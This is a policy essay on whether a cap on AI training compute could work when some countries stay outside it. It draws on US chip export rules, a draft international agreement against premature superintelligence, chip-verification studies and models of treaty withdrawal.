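A compute cap could restrict the size of a single AI training run, measured in FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations), or the number of chips that anyone may run without supervision. Limiting what a finished model can do would be more direct, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting specialised AI chips, because an advanced model needs thousands of them and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them. The proposal counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen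 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Chips, unlike tanks, can be used from another country. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without importing any. A rule on computing power therefore has to specify whether it applies based on the chips' location, owner or user.

### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still try to use such chips abroad by having a foreign subsidiary buy them or by renting capacity in someone else's data centre.

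In November 2023 the United States began requiring a licence to supply the chips to any company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiaries, wherever they were. On paper, Chinese companies could no longer avoid the licensing rules by buying through foreign subsidiaries. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This made it unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

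It is unclear whether Chinese AI companies used the intervening year to buy high-end chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell models, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). It was also unclear how many chips had been exported that year (NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*). Any that did arrive could stay in use, because the bureau did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using or servicing them. The guidance does not define that term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

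Renting is harder to trace, because the Chinese user never takes delivery of a chip. The bureau gave no figure for how much renting takes place when it announced a rule against it in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). However, the rule gives data centres that already supply Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, which suggests that the bureau believes such data centres exist.

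Worldwide chip counts are only a partial guide because they record owners, not users. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. Chips that a Chinese company rents from an American or Malaysian owner would presumably not appear in the Chinese figure.

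Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have also been smuggled into China itself. The estimate is rough, but even the low figure would be enough for a very large data centre.

### Whom the American rule of November 2026 covers

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.)

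The main test is who uses the computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide significant computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The second part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The table compares both parts with the older requirement.

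| Requirement | What decides whether a supplier needs a licence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Chinese companies, since 2023 | Headquarters of the company receiving the chips, or of its ultimate parent | Worldwide |
| Remote access, since November 2026 | Headquarters of the company using the computing power, or of its ultimate parent | Worldwide |
| Five named countries, since November 2026 | Location of the chips, with an exemption for American companies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |

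Suppose a Norwegian company wants to buy 5,000 advanced chips for a data centre in Norway. The remote access rule does not apply if it plans to rent them to a German company, but the supplier needs a licence if the customer is Chinese. The location test would not restrict an American company building a data centre in Malaysia, but its supplier would still need a licence if the company planned to rent that much capacity to a Chinese customer.

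"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is about 758 H100-equivalents, using the conversion in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that their operator has linked to work as one. So a Chinese company could apparently still rent a smaller amount at each of several unconnected sites. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

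The rule still applies if a data centre changes customers after delivery. Its owner or operator needs a licence once the centre starts supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. Enforcement depends heavily on the data centres, which have to investigate who ultimately owns or controls their customers.

The bureau will decide applications case by case and may approve them, and the rule does not limit how much training American companies do, so it is not a compute cap. The countries that host the data centres have not agreed to anything. The bureau warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they buy. It can threaten this because so much of the world's computing power depends on American technology.

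### What the draft agreement provides for states that stay out

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under their draft, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that amount. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

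The draft is meant to leave no coverage gap. The table shows how it would treat members and non-members. The Executive Council, which would run the coalition, would at first consist of the United States and China.

| Subject | States that join | States that do not join |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Buying equipment to make AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees | Presumption of denial |
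| Buying other advanced chips, or the equipment to make them | No restriction | Only with the coalition's authorisation and tracking |
| Existing clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared, and in monitored facilities within 120 days | No right to unsupervised chips that could lead to superintelligence, but no procedure for collecting them |
| Renting chips located in a member state | Allowed, under monitoring | Allowed, under monitoring |
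| Checks | Continuous monitoring on site, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year | Requests for information, and intelligence gathering by members |
| Response to suspected work on superintelligence | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | The same |

The third row covers far more than AI chips. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better as advanced, so a non-member would also need the coalition's permission to import ordinary computer and phone chips.

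The draft is much more relaxed about renting chips than the new American rule. A company from a non-member state could use chips in a member state's data centre, because inspectors there would check that nobody was breaking the training limits. The location of the chips matters more than the nationality of the user. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban on cloud access for non-members among the draft's policies, but it appears only in the notes, as an option the coalition could add later.

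The draft encourages member governments to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries. It does not require them to do so, or to spy on non-members, because its authors think the danger gives them reason enough. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, apparently including those from outside the coalition.

The draft would in effect apply the training limit to countries that never signed it. A training run no larger than DeepSeek-V3's could break the limit, and under the draft's definitions the coalition would assume that anyone who did so without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. Article XII allows members to act against such an attempt by any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party". They would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency,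 a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

Under the draft, an attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, could not aim at regime change or annexation, and would have to stop once the threat ended. The attacker would also have to explain publicly what it was targeting and why. But one member could act alone, and the Executive Council would review the action only afterwards. The council decides by consensus, so a finding against the United States or China would apparently need that country's own vote.

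The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and say that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run in a foreign data centre is not obviously an armed attack. Members would promise one another not to retaliate for these actions, but that promise would not bind the state under attack.

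### Taiwan, joining and leaving

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles and admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar declaration on AI would put Taiwan's factories under inspection without making it a member. If Taiwan refused, the coalition would have much less control over the supply of new chips.

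The draft agreement is intended to include as many countries as possible, but like the 1990 CFE Treaty, it has no accession article. The Executive Council could presumably add one, since it can amend the agreement without the other members' consent. That power might also discourage some governments from joining, because two other countries could rewrite the rules they had accepted.

A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would then face the same restrictions and possible use of force as a state that had never joined. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for these terms. They had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

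### Why the authors want every country covered

Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so the agreement can allow no exceptions. They also doubt that a partial agreement would last. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years.

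They expect almost all other countries to follow the United States and China, partly out of concern about AI and partly because membership would be the only legal way to buy AI chips. The draft is stricter about factory equipment than about chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that built its own factories and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

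The authors spell out the use of force, which many treaties leave implicit, because they think a clear threat deters better and is easier to keep within limits. They cite the sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but add that precedents show only that governments can do such things, not that they work.

The paper also answers several objections. The most basic is that governments would not agree to any of this. The paper concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025, but argues that this would change if leaders understood the danger. That may be right about the two leading countries, but it is a weaker answer for a country that shares the worry and does not trust the United States and China to run the coalition.

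Another objection is that tracking down old chips is wasted effort because new production will soon dwarf them. The authors reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. This is a good reply, and it makes non-members a bigger problem for the draft. The coalition could cut off their supply of new chips, but they would keep the chips they already had, with no inspectors and no deadline for declaring them.

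Some readers may also think it reckless to leave any AI chips in existence, because a government that broke the agreement could train a dangerous model before others could stop it. If the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the extra risk to keep the benefits of existing AI, and rely on monitoring and enforcement to contain that risk. They admit that countries outside the agreement are one of the main threats to its success, and that it is hard to predict how well their measures would work.

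### Finding and tracking chips outside the agreement

A non-member might have data centres that other governments have not found, or known ones that no foreigner may inspect. Research on verification has concentrated on the undiscovered ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Still, nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but a state outside the agreement could deny surveillance aircraft access to its airspace and withhold its power companies' help with checks on electricity use.

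They are more optimistic about tracking new chips. So few factories can make them that inspectors could follow each chip from production to installation, and in the worst case governments could halt production. This would work against non-members as long as the factories were in countries that cooperated. The smuggling estimate for China suggests that many chips get past export controls when one country enforces them against another. Smuggling might fall if the United States and China enforced the controls together.

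Koopmanschap and Barten assume that once the authorities find hidden chips, they will monitor or dismantle them. The coalition would have no authority to do either in a non-member state. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not examine sovereignty, how the United States and China would check each other, or what should happen after someone detects a violation.

In an earlier study with a narrower scope, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading their report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could verify a bilateral agreement. That question leaves out a third country that has many chips and turns inspectors away. They do say that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer places, so that fewer governments are crucial to an agreement. This approach is sensible,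 but it helps little once a country outside the agreement already has the chips. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several smaller sites may be able to train a model together.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set the goal of verifying that "no actor" has hidden AI data centres, which would include non-members. They describe six independent methods of verification, including security features on the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews with staff. National intelligence is the only one they say a government may be able to use on its own. Their study covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, but much less computing than that would exceed the limit in the draft agreement.

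The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach that limit, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how efficiently the chips run.

| H100-equivalents | Why the size matters | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored | 2 years |
| About 758 | Threshold in the American remote access rule | 15 days |
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably find | 28 hours |
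| 100,000 | A very large data centre, hard to conceal | Under 3 hours |

A data centre too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore exceed the draft's training limit in a few days. Inside the coalition, governments could look for smaller clusters through compulsory reporting, sales records and inspections, but the draft still allows two years to find all those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. In a non-member state, the coalition would have to rely mostly on sales records, informants and spies, so it could probably enforce a limit there only on clusters far larger than the 16 H100-equivalents it would allow its own members.

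## Whether a limit on AI computing power could tolerate uncovered countries

A compute cap would almost certainly leave out some countries at first. Some writers think a few states that hold most of the chips, or control their production, could run a cap anyway. Scher and colleagues disagree and write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective.

### The case for a cap among a few states

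Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 that the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find nearly all existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. They would then raise a shared limit on what AI systems can do, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

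The blogger Scott Alexander wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of its authors. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he expects the two powers to bring in other countries eventually by offering them data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. But he says this "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI.

The plan also allows for some hidden chips. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that either would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage by secretly training military AI on the other 1.5 percent. Alexander applies this estimate to cheating by China or the United States, but if it is right, it should also hold for a third country with a similar number of chips.

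The project's position is a little stricter than Alexander's. The deal would ultimately include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors. Most countries have neither, so the plan could still leave them out.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the supplier countries matter most. He proposes an agreement to withhold the most advanced AI chips from countries that do not meet international safety standards. Only a few countries would need to take part actively, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods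 under export control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date so quickly that a country outside the agreement could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield expects the suppliers to keep cooperating, since none of them would want to equip a "compute haven" that undercut its own rules, as tax havens undercut other countries' taxes.

Belfield thought China would probably stay out of the international agency that set those standards. That is a serious weakness for a cap, because Chinese companies can design and make AI chips themselves. The best version of the argument therefore combines the two proposals, with China, the United States and the main supplier states as members and other countries free to stay out.

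### The case that one uncovered country defeats it

Scher and colleagues base their case mainly on how bad a single failure would be. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. The world has survived those four exceptions. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI agreement with four such exceptions would have failed completely.

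They also point out that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by a factor of about three each year, so a country could come closer to building a dangerous model without buying more chips. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. Coalition members would restrict such research, but a country outside the coalition would not have promised to do so.

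Koopmanschap and Barten start from the similar principle that any place with enough computing power to break an agreement must be under control. Baker and colleagues give a more political reason for wide coverage: governments may refuse to limit their own AI if others gain an advantage by carrying on.

Scher and colleagues' draft does not depend on every country signing, however, because the coalition could suppress dangerous AI work in those that refused. In their view, a cap can survive a country's refusal to join as long as the coalition does not leave that country alone. The CFE parties left the Baltic states alone and had no power to do otherwise.

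### How low the limit is

Much of their disagreement seems to come from wanting the cap to do different things, though neither side puts it this way. Plan A is meant to keep two rivals level while both advance, and 1.5 percent of the world's chips would hardly upset that balance. Scher and colleagues want to keep everyone below a danger threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips, so 1.5 percent is about 300,000. If each had the capacity of an H100, together they would need about an hour to complete the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

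Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits from four proposals. The last column of the table shows how many chips a country would need to reach each limit in 100 days under Scher and colleagues' efficiency assumptions.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | About 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,200 |
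| Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | About 120,000 |

A country could reach the lowest limit with a cluster not much bigger than one that fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Reaching the highest would take a data centre drawing roughly 120 megawatts, which satellites should find unless it was very well hidden. A high limit therefore tolerates far more countries outside the agreement than a low one does. But training below a high limit has to be safe, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether it would be. Scher and colleagues are right about coverage if they are right about where the danger begins.

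### How chips differ from tanks

Estonia's location was central to Russia's complaint because a tank based there could have driven to Pskov. Russia would have cared much less about the same tank in Portugal. Physical distance hardly matters for chips. An uncovered country is within a participant's reach if the participant's companies can own or rent chips there, if fast networks connect the two countries, or if the participant's suppliers can ship chips in. Malaysia is within reach of both China and the United States, while a neighbouring country with no large data centres is not within reach of either.

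Several uncovered countries can also pose a danger together because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, separate sites may be able to train a model jointly. If three countries each had a third of the necessary chips, counting them separately could miss the danger.

After 2004, any tanks in Estonia would have belonged to Estonia or its allies, so Russia would have known which side they were on. But an AI chip can belong to an American company, sit in a Malaysian data centre and train a model for a Chinese customer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that all three governments may then claim authority over what happens in the data centre. Whether any of them has real control depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

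One dataset covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of them, but these made up 48 percent of the total by investment value, and 56 percent among projects reported to involve AI. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects, with 5 percent of the value, though this is probably an undercount. If these figures are roughly right, Washington could apply a cap to much of the computing power in countries that never signed one. It would count computing power by the company operating it rather than by territory, much as the CFE parties counted Soviet tanks in the Baltic states by owner in 1991.

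Plan A would deliberately put chips in third countries. The United States might build new data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's new chips without attacking the other's territory and risking a world war. The foreign sites are meant as a safeguard, unlike the allied weapons on third countries' soil that worried Russia. It is less clear why Mongolia or Canada would agree to host data centres that a great power might one day need to destroy.

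Uncovered countries are a bigger problem for a limit on chips than for one on tanks in two other ways. NATO would have needed a month or more to bring heavy brigades to the Baltic states, but a company can rent chips already running in an uncovered country without moving anything. NATO could also have withdrawn its tanks, whereas a model trained in an uncovered country can be copied anywhere.

### Three ways to count the same chips

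An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the counting rule. Countries A and B have each agreed to a limit of 100 units of computing power. Each has exactly 100 units at home, which its own companies own and use. A third country, outside the agreement, hosts another 30.

A's companies own 20 of those 30 units. They rent 15 to companies from B and use five themselves. Local companies own and use the other 10.

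| What counts toward a participant's cap | A's total | B's total | Units nobody counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Chips its companies own | 120 | 100 | 10 |
| Chips its companies use | 105 | 115 | 10 |
| Chips with any of these links | 120 | 115 | 10 |

If the agreement counts by territory, as the 1990 CFE Treaty did, both participants comply, and their companies can keep expanding abroad.

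Counting by owner puts A 20 units over the cap, even though B's companies use most of those chips. A's companies could bring A back to 100 by selling the 20 units to a local company. B could keep renting, so only the chips' ownership would change.

Counting by user comes closest to showing who benefits, and it puts B furthest over the limit. But it is the hardest rule to check, because customers can change from one week to the next and inspectors would have to rely on data centres to know who their customers really are.

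The last rule counts 15 units twice, once for A as owner and once for B as user. The adapted treaty would likewise have counted an American tank in Germany twice, under both countries' ceilings. The rule would still apply after the sale to a local company, because the new owner's customers would still be companies from A and B. It would not limit the 10 units that local companies both own and use. Only the country itself or its chip suppliers could limit those.

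### When outside growth would push a participant to leave

If the uncovered stock doubled every year, its 30 units would pass each participant's cap of 100 after about 21 months. If A and B counted every chip linked to their companies, only the 10 local units could grow outside the caps, and they would take about 40 months to pass 100, more than a year and a half longer.

None of the works discussed here gives the share of the participants' computing power that an outsider would need before a participant left the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, comes closest. In Finke's scenario, the NATO states and China accept a limit on training while some weaker countries stay out. One of those countries then buys enough chips for a single training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them, which would put it on roughly equal terms with the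 leading signatories.

For such cases Finke recommends letting a signatory withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Even without the clause, a government might invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, as most of the NATO states did when they suspended the CFE Treaty. Finke thinks an outsider's chance of overtaking the signatories is one of the likelier grounds for this.

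Finke's test depends on what one training run needs, so an outsider could meet it well before its stock matched a participant's. If the limit is what 100 units can do in three months, 30 units can do the same in ten months. Under a literal reading of the test, the country in the example could meet it on the first day.

A participant that waited until the uncovered stock reached 100 units would also be too late, because it would still have to give notice and perhaps build new data centres. Finke notes that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months. The table applies the notice and construction times to the invented example, assuming that a participant may not start building until its notice period ends.

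| Time A needs before it can exceed its cap | When A must give notice | Uncovered stock at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months' notice | Month 17 | 79 units |
| 4 months' notice and 4 months' building | Month 13 | 63 units |
| 4 months' notice and 12 months' building | Month 5 | 40 units |

So a cautious government might want to leave when the outsider had only 40 percent of the computing power that the government's own limit allowed. Once A had given notice, B would have to prepare as well, and the agreement might end long before any outsider caught up. A longer notice period would make this worse, although people usually expect one to make treaties more stable.

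The historical evidence is mixed. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, President George W. Bush cited "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", which would come from outside the treaty. By contrast, only North Korea has withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it blamed American policy, although India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons without ever joining. The nuclear powers in that treaty may have been able to tolerate the newcomers because their own arsenals were much larger. This fits Finke's view that participants leave when an outsider threatens to catch up with them.

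Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 even though NATO then had hardly any forces in the Baltic states. A government that already wants to leave a treaty can cite uncovered countries as a reason even when they hold little of what the treaty limits. An agreement on AI computing power could make this harder by specifying how much growth in uncovered countries justifies withdrawal, though that would not stop a determined government.

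A cap that rises slowly may work better than a complete freeze when some countries are outside the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. But if the leader keeps using just 0.86 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, the follower never overtakes it. Gan's follower is a rival power, but a country outside an agreement would be in much the same position because it has not promised to stop.

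These results depend on how the follower makes progress. In Gan's example, 81 percent of the follower's progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Under Plan A, frontier training centres would publish their architectures and training methods, which would make cheating easier to detect but would also help countries outside the deal. The project might reply that those countries would still lack the chips.

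An uncovered country could also make it harder for the participants to trust each other. Gan finds that a pause between two rivals becomes harder to sustain as chips accumulate, because a country that cheated could catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months after two years. After 18.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, cooperation fails from the start. Gan does not model secret projects in third countries, but they would presumably make monitoring more expensive, since a rival's inspectors could not search a data centre in a country outside the agreement.

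### When a gap would be tolerable

Together, these arguments suggest four conditions under which a cap could work with some countries outside it. No single author lists them.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The participants control the supply of new chips | Factory records match the chips installed in known data centres | On the order of a million chips have no known owner |
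| Participants' companies cannot escape the cap abroad | Data centres' records trace owners and customers to their parent companies | Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for 53 percent of projects |
| The largest training run possible outside is not dangerous | Yearly tests of models trained at that scale | Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training |
| Participants can respond before an outsider catches up | Measured growth outside is slow compared with notice and building times | Finke suggests four months' notice, but no agreement exists |

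The two conditions about chips and companies mostly require record-keeping, and governments could meet them if they wanted to. The United States already tries to control which Chinese companies use American chips abroad. Participants could test their records by asking the owners of selected data centres in uncovered countries for full customer lists and checking these against what intelligence agencies know.

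The condition about dangerous training runs is much harder to meet, and it can stop holding without any visible change. If training requirements keep falling threefold each year, the example's 30 units could do after 13 months what 100 units could do at the start, even if the country bought no more chips. Participants that shared in these efficiency gains would keep their lead, which is enough for a cap meant to preserve a balance. The lead would not be enough for a cap meant to prevent superintelligence, so each year participants would have to lower the amount of computing power they tolerated outside the agreement.

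Past slow growth could also be misleading, because growth can speed up suddenly, as NATO's deployments in the Baltic states did after 2014. An uncovered country might have few chips for years and then build quickly because a company from a participating country offered to pay. Tracking orders for chips, power connections and cooling equipment would give earlier warning than counting the chips already running each year.

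Most countries could probably stay outside a cap without doing it much harm, because they have few AI chips and could not get many if suppliers refused to sell. The exceptions are countries with large data centres, chip factories, or enough money and electricity to build quickly. Participants would need to bring those countries in early, through an accession procedure that worked from the first day, unlike the adapted treaty's. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent losing access, so refusing to sell to them could quickly lead them to look for another supplier.
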